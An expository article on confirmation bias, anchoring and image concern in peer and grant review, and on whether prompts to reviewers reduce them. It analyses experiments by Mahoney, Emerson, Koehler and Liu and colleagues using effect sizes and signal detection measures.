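# Confirmation bias, anchoring and concern about one's image in reviewing others' work, and whether prompts to reviewers reduce them

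## What the three biases are and how a biased rating is detected

A reviewer, or rater, is anyone who judges another person's work or record and gives it a score or verdict. A journal sends a manuscript to two or three scientists in the same field, a funder convenes a panel to score grant proposals, a university department ranks applicants, and a manager rates staff once a year. Lee (2012) notes in *A Kuhnian Critique of Psychometric Research on Peer Review* that the final decisions of editors and grant panels closely track the average recommendation of their reviewers.

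Three of the biases that can distort a rating have more to do with the rater than with the author. Confirmation bias comes from what the rater already believes, anchoring from a number or verdict the rater has already seen, and image concern from worry about how the rating will make the rater look. Some organisations try to reduce these biases with a prompt, a short text that raters see before or while they rate and that leaves their options unchanged. To tell whether a prompt helps, one needs to know what each bias is and what would count as evidence of it.

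### Confirmation bias, anchoring and perception bias

Nickerson (1998), in *Confirmation Bias*, defined the bias as seeking or interpreting evidence in ways that favour existing beliefs, expectations or a hypothesis being tested. In reviewing, it means judging work more favourably when it agrees with the reviewer's views. For example, a scientist who has argued for years that a therapy works might review two equally careful studies of it, each with the same number of patients, and recommend the one that finds a benefit but criticise the other, which finds none, for its small sample. Nickerson stresses that the bias is usually unwitting, unlike a lawyer's deliberately one-sided case. This reviewer would probably insist, sincerely, that the sample was too small. People can show the bias even towards hypotheses in which they have no stake.

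Confirmation bias may come partly from a mistake in weighing evidence. Suppose a reviewer suspects that an author is careless and then finds two wrong page numbers in the references. The strength of this evidence is the probability of such slips if the author is careless, divided by their probability if the author is careful. If the two probabilities are 0.5 and 0.4, the ratio is 1.25, and the slips are very weak evidence of carelessness. Nickerson reviews evidence that people often consider only the first probability. A reviewer who does this becomes more suspicious because the slips fit the suspicion.

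Anchoring is giving a judgement that stays too close to a number or verdict met earlier. The classic demonstration comes from Tversky and Kahneman's *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). The two psychologists spun a wheel of fortune in front of their participants, asked whether, for example, the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below the number that came up, and then asked for an estimate. Participants who had seen 10 gave a median estimate of 25. Those who had seen 65 gave a median of 45. Payoffs for accuracy did not reduce the effect. The anchor can also be the person's own unfinished work: students with five seconds to estimate 8×7×6×5×4×3×2×1 gave a median of 2,250, while others who saw the same numbers in rising order gave 512. (The answer is 40,320.)

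*Bias Mitigation Training for Program Staff and Reviewers* (2024), a handout from the Health Research Alliance, an association of non-profit research funders, illustrates anchoring with a panel member who has noted several strengths in an application, hears Reviewer 1 criticise it, and decides to lower the score. The example is a poor fit for the handout's own definition of anchoring, which is holding on to a prior view despite conflicting evidence. This panel member instead gives up a prior view and drifts towards the first opinion voiced. That is not always an error, because Reviewer 1 may have spotted a real flaw, and an observer who sees only the lowered score cannot tell whether the change was justified.

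Perception bias has no settled meaning. The entry *Perception bias* in the Catalog of Bias, an online reference on errors in health research, uses it for a general tendency to be subjective about people and events, including unconscious stereotypes. The Health Research Alliance handout does not include it among its thirteen kinds of bias in reviewing. Here it means a rating distorted by the rater's concern about how authors, colleagues or organisers will see them. For example, a junior researcher who must sign a report on a senior colleague's manuscript might recommend minor revisions despite thinking it deserves rejection. Journals that hide reviewers' names remove some of this temptation. Lee and Schunn (2011) observe in *Social Biases and Solutions for Procedural Objectivity* that masking keeps reviewers from using their reports to seek an author's favour.

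Psychologists study concern about one's image under other names. Evaluation apprehension is a participant's anxious wish to earn a good verdict from the experimenter, or at least to avoid a bad one. Impression management, as Leary and Kowalski (1990) define it in *Impression Management*, is the process by which people control the impressions that others form of them. In the experiment reported in *Assessment of the existence of the anxiety component in evaluation apprehension*, people high in evaluation apprehension rated photographs more positively than people low in it, yet the two groups did not differ in measured anxiety. The proposed explanation was a drive to present oneself well. Rating photographs as a volunteer is very different from reviewing manuscripts, but the result makes it plausible that raters' concern for their own image can affect the scores they give.

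Reviewers usually do not notice their own confirmation bias or anchoring, but they may know when concern about their image has changed a review. This difference matters for designing a remedy. A junior researcher reviewing a senior colleague's manuscript may know that their written verdict is kinder than their private one, and would learn nothing new from reading that such a bias exists.

### Why disagreement does not prove bias

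Reviewers disagree a great deal. A common measure is single-rater reliability, roughly the correlation between two reviewers' scores for the same submissions, where 1 is perfect agreement. Lee collected figures of 0.25 to 0.37 for three programmes at the US National Science Foundation and about 0.2 for the Australian Research Council. For comparison, reliability is about 0.6 for essay markers and about 0.2 for readers of Rorschach inkblots.

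Lee gives reasons not to treat disagreement between reviewers as evidence that they are arbitrary or prejudiced. An editor may deliberately choose one reviewer for statistics and another for theory, and a paper can be strong in one and weak in the other. Two reviewers can also agree that novelty matters but disagree about what is novel. Lee cites an analysis of more than 400 reviews of 153 psychology manuscripts, which found that pairs of reviewers rarely made the same critical points or contradicted each other. They mostly wrote about different things.

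Low agreement can also be an artefact of which submissions a researcher looks at. One study of 25 proposals that the US National Institutes of Health had already funded put agreement at exactly zero. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021), in *When zero may not be zero*, showed that such a result is likely whenever the sample contains only top proposals, because the differences in quality that reviewers could agree on have gone. Across the full range of submissions at two agencies their estimates exceeded 0.6. (Figures like these compare only if they count the same number of raters. In one Australian data set the reliability was 0.17 for a single reviewer and 0.46 for the average of about four.)

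Agreement among reviewers doesn't show that they are unbiased, either. If every member of a panel favours famous universities to the same degree, their ratings can agree closely and all be biased.

Erosheva and colleagues point out that no accepted gold standard exists for judging either grant review or journal review, so researchers can't detect bias by comparing each score with the true quality of the work. Partly because good tests were lacking, Lee, Sugimoto and colleagues (2013), in *Bias in peer review*, concluded that it was still uncertain whether many supposed reviewer biases existed and how large they were.

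An experiment can detect bias without a standard for how good the work really is, because both groups of raters judge the same work. The researcher prepares it in two versions that differ in a single feature that should not matter, assigns raters to the versions at random, and compares the average scores. Raters still disagree within each group, but only chance decides which group gets the harsh raters, the lenient ones and the specialists. The researcher can therefore calculate how often chance alone would produce a gap as large as the observed one. Researchers often report the gap as an effect size, d, which is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. If scores typically spread by one point, a gap of half a point gives d = 0.5.

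Lee and Schunn describe a 1999 experiment in which evaluators rated job applicants with identical CVs as more hirable, and their teaching, research and service experience as more adequate, when the name was male. So the reasons raters give are a poor guide to what influenced their ratings. The experiment measured gender bias and doesn't show how large the three biases above are, but the same design can be used to test for them.

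Lee and Schunn also describe a 1982 study whose weaker design shows why the comparison group matters. Researchers took articles that prestigious psychology journals had already published and resubmitted them to the same journals under invented names from obscure institutions. The journals rejected nearly 90% of them, compared with their usual rejection rate of 80%, although published articles ought to do better than average submissions. But the study can't show how many of these rejections were due to the new names and affiliations, because no second set of reviewers received the same articles under the original affiliations. Reviewers agree so little that a good many of the articles would have been rejected on a second attempt anyway.

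To test for confirmation bias, a researcher can reverse the direction of a paper's results and keep the methods identical. To test for anchoring, they can vary the earlier number, and to test for concern about one's image, they can vary whether anyone will learn who gave the score. *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review* (Liu, Jecmen and colleagues, 2023) describes a test for anchoring on a reviewer's own first score. Some reviewers scored a flawed paper, saw a correction and could then revise their scores, while others saw only the corrected paper. If reviewers anchor, the revised scores should be lower than the scores from people who never saw the flaw. Liu and colleagues judged that they couldn't run the test at a real conference, where nobody controls the quality of the papers or the strength of the authors' replies, so they built a mock one. They also hid the purpose from participants,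 because knowing it might have changed their behavior.

That last precaution is hard to apply in research on prompts, because warning raters about a bias also reveals what the experimenter is looking for. Raters may then score better partly because they want to please the experimenter.

### Separating bias from error

A gap between average scores shows that the irrelevant feature affected the ratings, but not whether raters held two groups to different standards or had trouble telling good work from bad. Signal detection theory separates these two explanations. Psychologists first applied it to perception, such as hearing a faint tone, and Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, list the selection of job applicants among its uses.

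The theory pictures each piece of work as giving the rater an impression of strength. Strong work gives a higher impression on average, but the impressions overlap, and the rater accepts whatever clears some bar. Let H be the share of strong work that the rater accepts and F the share of weak work that the rater accepts. The function z turns a share into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations: z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1, and z(0.16) is about −1. Then

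d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between a rater's average impression of strong work and that of weak work. A rater with a d′ of zero cannot tell them apart. Low sensitivity means many errors, which researchers also call noise. The criterion, c, is the position of the rater's threshold for accepting work, measured from the midpoint between the two averages. A rater with a negative c leans towards accepting work, and one with a positive c leans towards rejecting it. Bias towards a group appears as a different criterion for that group.

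Suppose reviewers accept 70% of strong papers and 40% of weak papers by favoured authors, and 60% and 30% by everyone else.

For favoured authors, z(0.70) = 0.52 and z(0.40) = −0.25. So d′ = 0.52 + 0.25 ≈ 0.78 (calculated from the unrounded z-values), and c = −½(0.52 − 0.25) ≈ −0.14.

For the others, z(0.60) = 0.25 and z(0.30) = −0.52. So d′ is again about 0.78, and c is about +0.14.

The reviewers are equally able to tell strong papers from weak ones in both groups, but they accept both kinds more often from favoured authors because they set the bar about 0.27 standard deviations lower for them. Someone who looked only at the strong papers, where the acceptance rate is 70% for favoured authors and 60% for the others, might conclude that reviewers recognise quality better in favoured authors.

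Axt and Lai argue in *Reducing Discrimination* that unequal outcomes can shrink in two ways, using the example of a company choosing interns. The company could warn its evaluators about gender favouritism, which changes who benefits from their errors. Or it could work out which criteria predict success in the job and stress those, which reduces the number of errors. The table applies this idea to the reviewers above, with 100 strong and 100 weak papers from each group.

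| | Sensitivity (d′) | Accepted, favoured authors | Accepted, others | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.78 | 70 strong + 40 weak = 110 | 60 strong + 30 weak = 90 | 20 |
| Same criterion for both groups (c = 0) | 0.78 | 65 strong + 35 weak = 100 | 65 strong + 35 weak = 100 | 0 |
| Old criteria, fewer errors | 2.5 | 92 strong + 13 weak = 105 | 87 strong + 8 weak = 95 | 10 |

Removing the bias closes the gap, but reviewers still reject 35 of every 100 strong papers. Raising sensitivity only halves the gap, but it cuts reviewers' errors from 70 to 21 per group. Which is fairer depends on whether one objects more to unequal treatment or to wrong verdicts. Axt and Lai suggest that reducing noise could be the more effective way to cut discrimination when judgements are very noisy and the bias is small, as may be true of grant review.

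The measure d′ reflects only sensitivity if the impressions of strong and weak work both follow normal curves with the same spread, and Stanislaw and Todorov note that this cannot be tested with accept-or-reject data. To calculate d′ and c, the researcher must also know which work is strong. Both are therefore used mostly in tasks with constructed materials, and studies of real manuscripts usually use average scores instead.

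### Three kinds of prompt

A bias-naming prompt tells raters that a bias exists or asks them to avoid it. A strategy prompt tells them what mental step to take, such as imagining that a study had produced the opposite result. A criteria prompt gives them a rule or standard for combining information, such as giving equal weight to methods and importance.

A prompt can name a bias or supply a strategy against it. According to an essay on the website Read the Sequences, people told to avoid anchoring still seem to anchor, so the essay recommends dwelling briefly on a number that is clearly wrong in the opposite direction from the anchor. Real guidance often mixes the two kinds of prompt. Health Research Alliance's *Bias Mitigation Training for Program Staff* (2024) has reviewers ask themselves, "Am I spending equal time and attention on each application?", which supplies a strategy without naming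 a bias. The same handout calls for clear criteria and scoring guidelines, and for discussing applications in random order to limit anchoring and confirmation bias. Random order is a change of procedure rather than a prompt, since it works whether or not reviewers think about it.

Each kind of prompt should affect ratings differently. A warning doesn't help raters tell strong work from weak, so it should at most bring the criteria together, as Axt and Lai found with a warning about favouritism based on looks. Criteria prompts should raise d′. Strategy prompts could do either, depending on the step they prescribe.

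This is also why a higher average score for one group does not by itself prove a fairer rating. Suppose a warning leads the reviewers in the example to accept 80% of strong papers and 53% of weak papers by the less favoured authors. Their average has gone up, which could look like a success. But sensitivity has hardly changed, the criterion has dropped from +0.14 to about −0.46, and the bias has reversed: the reviewers now accept 133 of these authors' 200 papers, against 110 from the group they used to favour. Some raters may even have raised their scores to look unprejudiced, which would replace one bias with a perception bias. If the two groups' work differs in quality, equal averages would not prove fairness either.

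## Journal reviewers and results that contradict their views

Mahoney (1977), in *Publication Prejudices*, tested reviewers for confirmation bias using a 1970s dispute among psychologists over whether rewards can backfire. Behaviourists, who change behaviour largely by rewarding it, gave children prizes for their work in class. Critics warned that a child who wins prizes for solving puzzles may lose interest in puzzles once the prizes stop.

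Mahoney chose 75 guest reviewers of the *Journal of Applied Behavior Analysis*, which promoted behaviourist methods, and asked them to review a short manuscript for a forthcoming volume. The manuscript described an invented experiment on preschool children. One group won toys for doing more puzzles, another had the puzzles but no toys, and a third had neither. Some weeks after the toys stopped, the researchers supposedly measured how much each group still played.

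Mahoney gave all the reviewers the same introduction and methods, but randomly assigned each reviewer to one of five versions of the manuscript. In one, the results favoured reward. In another, he swapped the labels on two curves in the graph so that the same data counted against it. A third ended after the methods, and he told its reviewers that the rest was still in preparation. The last two had ambiguous data and a discussion section, in which he interpreted the data as evidence either that reward had done no harm or that it had done harm.

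Mahoney received 67 reviews. Each rating had four options, which Mahoney scored 0, 2, 4 and 6. For the recommendation, 0 meant rejection and 6 meant acceptance without changes.

| Version | Reviewers | Methodology | Scientific contribution | Recommendation | Noticed an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Results favour reward | 12 | 4.2 | 4.3 | 3.2 | 25% |
| Results count against reward | 14 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 1.8 | 71.4% |
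| No results | 14 | 3.4 | 4.5 | 3.4 | 35.7% |
| Mixed results, discussion favours reward | 13 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 0.5 | 53.8% |
| Mixed results, discussion against reward | 14 | 2.7 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 28.6% |

Reviewers scored identical methods 4.2 when the results agreed with behaviourist views and 2.4 when they did not. Their recommendation scores were 3.2 and 1.8, respectively. Both differences have an effect size of about 0.8.

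The last column comes from a typing error that Mahoney had overlooked. The methods section described eight children divided into groups of three, which is impossible. Of the 12 reviewers who read results that agreed with their views, 3 pointed this out, compared with 10 of the 14 who read results that contradicted them.

Reviewers who saw no results recommended the manuscript as favourably as those who saw results that agreed with their views. Agreeable results therefore did little to help its chances, while contrary results hurt them. Mixed results hurt them even more, and a discussion that took the behaviourist side did not help. Confirmation bias alone doesn't predict that mixed results would do worse than contrary ones, so reviewers probably also disliked unclear findings, whichever way the author read them.

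### How much weight Mahoney's experiment can bear

Each version had only 12 to 14 reviewers, so a few people could change the results. If one more reviewer of the agreeable version had noticed the typing error, the difference in detection would no longer have been statistically significant, meaning too large to attribute easily to chance. The two mixed versions also show how unstable these percentages are, because reviewers caught the error more often when the discussion took the behaviourist side, the reverse of what confirmation bias predicts.

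The difference between the methodology ratings of 4.2 and 2.4 is less certain than it looks. A test across all five versions was not significant (F = 1.35, where chance alone produces a value around 1). Mahoney had planned to compare agreeable with contrary results, so it is legitimate to test that pair separately, and that difference was just significant. But the paper's confidence intervals are wrongly centred on the test statistics instead of on the differences between the averages. With the centre corrected and the width unchanged, the interval for the methodology difference runs from about 0.1 points, which is almost no effect, to 3.5 points, which is more than half the scale.

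Mahoney inferred the reviewers' beliefs from the journal they reviewed for, without asking them. Boudreau (2026), in *Field Experiments in the Science of Science*, objects that some of them may have welcomed evidence against reward. At least one seems to have done so, a reviewer who saw no results and wrote that the manuscript would merit publication only if the rewarded children got worse. Still, mixed beliefs would normally shrink the gap between the versions. Boudreau's more serious objection is that in groups this small, chance could easily have given one version the harsher reviewers. Boudreau treats the experiment as an important precursor that showed confirmation bias was possible but did not establish its size, and that seems right.

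Mahoney's figures on agreement need even more care. Asked how closely their recommendations would match those of other reviewers, the reviewers predicted 0.72 on average, and Mahoney reported an actual figure of 0.30. For methodology the two numbers were 0.69 and 0.03. This looks like wild overconfidence, and Mahoney called the difference striking. However, the reported figures can be reproduced from the tests that compared the five versions, using the standard formula

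agreement = (F − 1) / (F + k − 1)

where k is the number of reviewers per version, about 13. For methodology this gives 0.35 / 13.35, or 0.03. For the recommendation, where F was 6.69, it gives 0.30.

These numbers measure how far the versions' average scores differed, compared with the spread among reviewers of a single version. All five versions had the same methods, so even careful, unbiased reviewers would have produced a figure near zero for methodology. Erosheva and colleagues described the same problem for grant proposals of similar quality. The reviewers did disagree, as recommendations for the version without results had a standard deviation of 2.3 points on a six-point range. But the figure of 0.30 doesn't measure how far their agreement fell short of what they expected.

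### Agreeable results or significant results?

A reviewer may mark down a study that found no effect because they believe the effect exists, or because they find such studies less interesting. Only the first is confirmation bias. Mahoney's experiment separates the two fairly well, because the results that agreed with reviewers' views were as clear-cut as those that contradicted them. Later experiments with more reviewers often tested the preference for significant results instead.

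The best known is by Emerson and colleagues (2010), who sent a fabricated trial to reviewers for two orthopaedic journals. *Positive-outcome bias in peer review*, a summary by the European Association of Science Editors (EASE), reports 210 completed reviews. In one version of the trial, an antibiotic regimen prevented infection better than its rival, and in the other the two did equally well. Reviewers recommended publication 97.3% of the time for the first version and 80.0% for the second. They scored the methods sections, which were identical, 8.24 in the first version and 7.53 in the second. Emerson and colleagues also planted errors in both versions, and reviewers found an average of 0.41 in the first and 0.85 in the second. Mahoney found the same pattern with a typing error, but his sample was much smaller and the error was accidental.

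The effect on recommendations came mostly from one journal, where 98% of reviewers recommended the positive version and 71% the other, according to Raloff in *Reviewers prefer positive findings*. The gap at the second journal was not statistically significant, and the overall totals imply roughly 96% against 91%. The experiment is strong evidence that these reviewers preferred a positive finding, but weak evidence that they favoured their own beliefs, because it is unclear whether they had any prior opinion about the two regimens.

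Malte Elson, Markus Huff and Sonja Utz (2020) found a smaller effect at a psychology conference that they organised. *Metascience on Peer Review* describes how they added an invented abstract to the real submissions and varied whether its main result was significant and whether the study was original or a replication. Neuroskeptic, in *Do Peer Reviewers Prefer Significant Results?*, reports that the 127 reviewers scored the significant version about 1 point higher out of 10 (p = 0.039, meaning chance alone would produce a gap this large about 4% of the time). Originality made no difference. Elson and colleagues thought the effect too small to change acceptance rates much.

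Neuroskeptic, a pseudonymous blogger who gave the conference's keynote, gives reasons why the result might not apply to journals. The abstracts had at most 300 words, so reviewers had little besides the result to judge. On the other hand, the conference's organisers supported open science, and its reviewers may have been unusually alert to unfair treatment of null results.

Chopra, Haaland and colleagues (2022), in *The Null Result Penalty*, tried to separate surprise from lack of statistical significance. They showed 480 economists short descriptions of studies, such as a trial of an $8,000 grant for students from low-income families. In one version the grant raised the share who finished a degree by 6.6 percentage points, and in the other by 1.1. The standard error, a measure of imprecision, was 2.9 in both, so only the larger effect was significant. The economists thought studies with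 a null result were 14.1 percentage points less likely to be published, and rated them lower in quality and importance.

Some descriptions included a forecast by experts. A forecast of no effect left the penalty for null results unchanged, which suggests that economists did not penalise these results only for being unexpected. A forecast of a large effect increased the penalty by 6.3 points. Economists therefore seem to prefer both significant results and expected ones, and the preference for significance seems stronger. But only 3.4% of the economists invited took part, and they predicted what journals would do with a hypothetical study rather than reviewing one.

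Researchers can isolate the effect of agreement with a belief by recruiting people with opposing beliefs. Koehler (1993) did this in *The Influence of Prior Beliefs on Scientific Judgments of Evidence Quality*. A blog post, *Koehler's influence on my prior beliefs* (2013), describes the method. Koehler sent materials to 195 parapsychologists and 131 sceptics, and 38% of the parapsychologists and 30% of the sceptics replied. They rated a hypothetical test of telepathy, which varied in whether it was well designed and whether it found an effect. Each group gave higher ratings to the study that agreed with its beliefs. A general preference for positive results would have led both groups to favour the study that found an effect.

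The sceptics showed the bias somewhat more strongly, though the difference was only marginally significant. In their written comments, however, the sceptics criticised the well-designed study less than the badly designed one, while the parapsychologists criticised both equally. Both groups volunteered for a postal survey about a question on which they had taken sides, so the effect is probably larger than in ordinary reviewing.

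In a 2010 online experiment, 711 academic psychologists each rated one short abstract of a study that tried to predict 40 behaviours, including alcohol consumption and willingness to share money, from either astrology or standard personality traits. Some abstracts reported successful predictions for 15 or more behaviours, and others for only one or two, about what chance would produce. The psychologists tended to rate the astrology study as better when its predictions failed. So they preferred the null result when they expected it, which a general preference for significant results can't explain. But almost every psychologist disbelieves in astrology, and reviewers seldom start with a belief that strong.

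The evidence is mixed on whether experience protects people from this bias. *How prior and p-value heuristics are used when interpreting data* describes a survey in which 623 biologists looked at ambiguous scatterplots that differed only in their labels. Many saw a stronger relationship when they had reason to expect one or when the label gave a small p-value, but expectations had less influence on the most experienced biologists. By contrast, Doebel and Hassani (2023), in *Prior Beliefs about Hypotheses Affect Psychological Scientists' and Undergraduates' Evaluations*, found that beliefs swayed scientists more than undergraduates.

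Records of real submissions show much less bias against null results. Okike, Kocher and colleagues (2008) found that *The Journal of Bone and Joint Surgery*, one of the two journals in the Emerson experiment, accepted positive and non-positive studies at similar rates. In *Publication bias in editorial decision making*, positive results had 1.30 times the odds of publication after adjustment for quality, with a confidence interval from 0.87 to 1.96, which is consistent with both no preference and nearly double the odds.

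These records don't refute the experiments, because outside the experiments, positive and null results come from different studies. Okike and colleagues suspect that null results are scarce largely because investigators don't submit them. If authors submit only their strongest null results, equal acceptance rates could hide a preference among reviewers for positive results.

### When distrusting a surprising result is rational

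Reviewers rarely rerun an analysis or repeat an experiment. As Boudreau points out, they judge new work by its plausibility and its consistency with what is already known. A physicist who receives a report of a perpetual-motion machine should suspect a mistake before reading the methods. So when reviewers give lower ratings to results that contradict their views than to results that support them, the difference is not always due to bias.

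A reviewer can rate the same methods differently depending on the result without making an error in reasoning. Suppose a reviewer is 90% sure that rewards do no lasting harm and believes that 80% of manuscripts like this one describe sound studies. Sound studies reach the right answer 90% of the time, and unsound ones 50% of the time. A sound study will then contradict the reviewer 18% of the time (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9), and an unsound one 50% of the time. The reviewer should therefore lower the probability that the study is sound from 80% to 59% if the result contradicts their view, and raise it to 87% if the result agrees.

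The calculation applies only to hidden faults, such as a careless assistant or an unreported change of plan. It gives no reason to mark down what is fully visible on the page, such as the way the researchers assigned children to groups. It also assumes that the reviewer has good reason to be 90% sure. Psychologists have good grounds for their confidence that astrology doesn't work, but the effects of reward were in open dispute when Mahoney ran the experiment. A reviewer who was 90% sure out of loyalty to a school of thought would get the same answer from the calculation, but it would rest on prejudice.

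Looking harder for flaws in results that contradict one's views is a separate problem. A surprising result is a reason to check more carefully, since the example implies that mistakes are more likely there. But the reviewer then has to allow for the extra checking when weighing the flaws it turns up. Both of Mahoney's versions with clear results contained the same typing error, yet an editor who read the reviews would have concluded that the manuscript with contrary results was the sloppier one. The reviewers' prior beliefs would have counted twice, first in where they looked for faults and again in the faults they listed.

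Edwards (1996) discusses the explanation that people accept arguments at face value when they fit their beliefs and scrutinise the others. The faults that such a reviewer reports can all be real, but the reviewer is still biased because they don't look as carefully for faults in manuscripts they agree with.

In a second experiment, Chopra and colleagues asked PhD students and early-career researchers how precise each study's main estimate was. Participants rated null results as less precise by about 1.3 standard deviations, although the statistical precision was the same. This is a clearer error than general doubt about a null result, which might be reasonable because a study can have hidden faults, whereas the standard error fully shows statistical precision. Chopra and colleagues concluded that faulty statistical reasoning explains part of the penalty for null results.

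### Review without results

Mahoney suggested that journals might ask reviewers to judge a study's relevance and methods without seeing its results. Reviewers then couldn't mark down the methods, or search harder for errors, because of the results. A prompt to imagine the opposite result, by contrast, relies on reviewers to discount a result they have seen.

A journal can hide a finished study's results from reviewers, or it can review the plan before anyone collects data. *No System Is Perfect* (Bloomfield, Rennekamp and Steenhoven, 2018) examines a volume of accounting papers whose plans were reviewed first. Authors submitted proposals, and the journal guaranteed publication of the successful ones if the authors kept their commitments, whether or not the results supported their predictions. The study compares this process with ordinary reviewing, using the papers themselves, comments at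 a conference, and surveys of authors and reviewers. This evidence can show a good deal about what researchers think of the process, but without random assignment it can't show how much the process reduces bias.

There is little direct experimental evidence on review before results are known. Chopra and colleagues argue that their findings support it, but they didn't test it. In Mahoney's study, a group that saw no results recommended the manuscript about as warmly as the group with agreeable results. That is encouraging for researchers with unwelcome findings, but it doesn't show that the reviewers judged the manuscript accurately. They may have given it the benefit of the doubt because it was unfinished. Only 5 of the 14 noticed the typing error. Several complained about the format, and one couldn't see how anyone could write an introduction and methods without having the results. A better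 test would send the same real manuscripts to some reviewers with the results and to others without, and count the flaws that each group caught.

When the results are removed, reviewers can still dislike the question. A behaviourist who thinks the harm done by rewards is a myth can call a study of that harm pointless before any data exist.

Reviewing studies before their results are known may also harm science by discouraging risky projects. *Why ex post peer review encourages high-risk research* (2021), a theoretical analysis of how the timing of review affects what researchers choose to study, suggests that review before results favours safer projects, and that research could shift if more journals adopted it. Reviewers are impressed when a risky project has succeeded, but if they see only the plan, they will expect it to fail. The analysis does not address whether the shift would be good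 or bad for science overall. Hiding the results of finished studies would probably have some of the same effect, because researchers would have less reason to gamble on a spectacular finding if they knew that reviewers would never see it.

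## Whether reviewers cling to their own first score

A reviewer's first score for a manuscript can become an anchor. Computer science conferences are a good place to look for this, because many of them let reviewers revise their scores after the authors reply to the reviews in a rebuttal.

Authors often complain that scores hardly change after rebuttal. Liu and colleagues quote the programme chair of a 2013 conference, who called the rebuttal stage "useless, except insofar as it can be cathartic to authors". The NeurIPS 2016 figure below is one of several they collect from past conferences. The other figures below come from *Does My Rebuttal Matter?* (Gao, Eger and colleagues, 2019) for ACL, *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues, 2025) for ICLR, and *From peer review nuances to best practices* (Lu, 2026) for EMNLP.

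| Conference | Field | Reviews | Reviews with a changed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2016 | Machine learning | 12,154 | 10% |
| ACL 2018 | Language technology | 3,870 | 13% |
| ICLR 2024 | Machine learning | 26,878 | 19% |
| ICLR 2025 | Machine learning | 46,353 | 25% |
| EMNLP 2025 | Language technology | 3,006 | 30% |

These percentages don't show that reviewers anchor, because nobody knows how many scores ought to have changed. The rebuttal may be weak, or the reviewer may object that the topic is dull, which no rebuttal can fix. Some reviewers don't have time to read the reply. At NeurIPS 2016, reviewers joined the discussion after the rebuttal for only 34% of reviews. Others may accept the reply but still mark the paper down for having been unclear, or may not want colleagues to see them change their minds. The scale also affects how many scores change. EMNLP reviewers could move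 by half a point, and 24% of all reviews moved by exactly that much. ACL reviewers gave whole numbers, so a slight change of mind would often not have changed the score.

### A graph that stopped moving

In a trial published in 2024, Liu and colleagues tried to rule out these other explanations. They recruited 108 researchers with recent publications in computing, 101 of them PhD students. Each reviewed one short paper, as if for a large AI conference, during a 30-minute video call.

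Liu and colleagues had invented the paper, which described a tool for detecting scams on a shopping website. Its main evidence was a graph in which ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5, started at 2.21. Half of the participants, the control group, saw the graph animated, with the rating climbing to 2.63. The other half saw the animation frozen on its first frame, where the rating reached only 2.23. The text around the graph was vague enough to fit both versions.

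Participants believed the study was about how new media, such as animations, affect reviews. This gave the researchers an excuse to ask about animated figures on the review form, where people who had seen none were to answer "N/A". When someone with the frozen graph did so, the experimenter acted confused, secretly put the working graph on the web page and asked the participant to reload it. The participant then saw the animation and could revise any part of the review. If anyone asked beforehand whether there should be an animation, the experimenter pretended not to know. Liu and colleagues planned to exclude anyone who guessed the real purpose, but nobody did.

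Besides hiding the purpose of the study, the deception gave reviewers no reason to blame the authors, because it attributed the problem to a browser fault. A reviewer who learns that the authors submitted the wrong graph may reasonably trust them less, and so keep a lower score without any anchoring.

By the end, both groups had seen the same paper and had the same reasons to trust its authors. Liu and colleagues had assigned participants at random, so the only systematic difference was that one group had already scored a weaker version. Without anchoring, the two groups' final scores should match, apart from random variation. Ordinary rebuttals can't provide this comparison, because a rebuttal answers a particular review. Reviewers in a control group would have to write a review before they could receive a rebuttal, so they too would have a first score to cling to.

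### Scores before and after the correction

Participants gave an Overall score from 1 to 10 and five category scores from 1 to 4. The correction should have most affected the Evaluation category, which covers how well the evidence supports the conclusions.

| Average score | Frozen graph, first score | Frozen graph, revised score | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall (1–10) | 5.52 | 5.91 | 6.04 |
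| Evaluation (1–4) | 1.91 | 2.39 | 2.35 |

Reviewers who had seen the frozen graph closed three-quarters of the gap in Overall scores. In the Evaluation category, they closed the whole gap and went slightly past the control group.

To test whether the remaining difference could be due to chance, Liu and colleagues compared every control score with every revised score (54 × 54 = 2,916 pairs). They calculated A, the share of pairs in which the control score was higher, counting each tie as half. A should be about 0.5 if nobody anchors and higher if people do. They then shuffled the scores between the groups 100,000 times to see how often chance alone produced an A at least as high.

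A was 0.50 for the revised Overall scores and 0.49 for the Evaluation scores (p = 0.61 for both). Liu and colleagues reported no evidence of anchoring. They concluded that scores at real conferences may stay the same because rebuttals do little to improve a paper or because reviewers don't take part.

They originally planned to compare only the average Overall scores. They switched to the test on pairs because the steps of a rating scale may not be equal, and they added the Evaluation category because the flaw was aimed at it. Liu's (2023) master's thesis on the same data, *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in the Conference Rebuttal Process*, reports the original test, in which the difference of 0.13 points was also not significant (p = 0.35).

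### How much anchoring the trial could have missed

The trial could have missed a great deal. Before recruiting, Liu and colleagues estimated that 100 participants would be enough to detect a difference of 0.25 points in the Overall score. This looks far too optimistic. For a one-sided test at the 5% level, the smallest difference that a trial has an 80% chance of detecting is roughly

2.49 × √(2 × variance / reviewers per group)

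They took their variances from reviews of papers at ICLR 2022, where the average variance was 1.53. With 50 reviewers per group, the formula gives a detectable difference of about 0.6 points. The participants disagreed more, with variances of 2.0 for the control scores and 2.5 for the revised ones, which raises the detectable difference to about 0.7 points.

But the frozen graph had lowered the Overall score by only 0.52 points. Even if every reviewer had refused to change anything, the trial would have had only slightly better than an even chance of detecting the anchoring. The final comparison would then have been between the first scores and the control scores, and Liu and colleagues' test of that difference gave p = 0.058, just short of significance. We therefore can't tell from the Overall scores whether anchoring was complete or absent.

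The Evaluation scores are more informative. The frozen graph lowered them by 0.44 points. After the correction, the 95% confidence interval for the remaining difference from the control group runs from about 0.30 points below to 0.37 above. This rules out complete anchoring, but reviewers may have made as little as a third of the adjustment they should have made.

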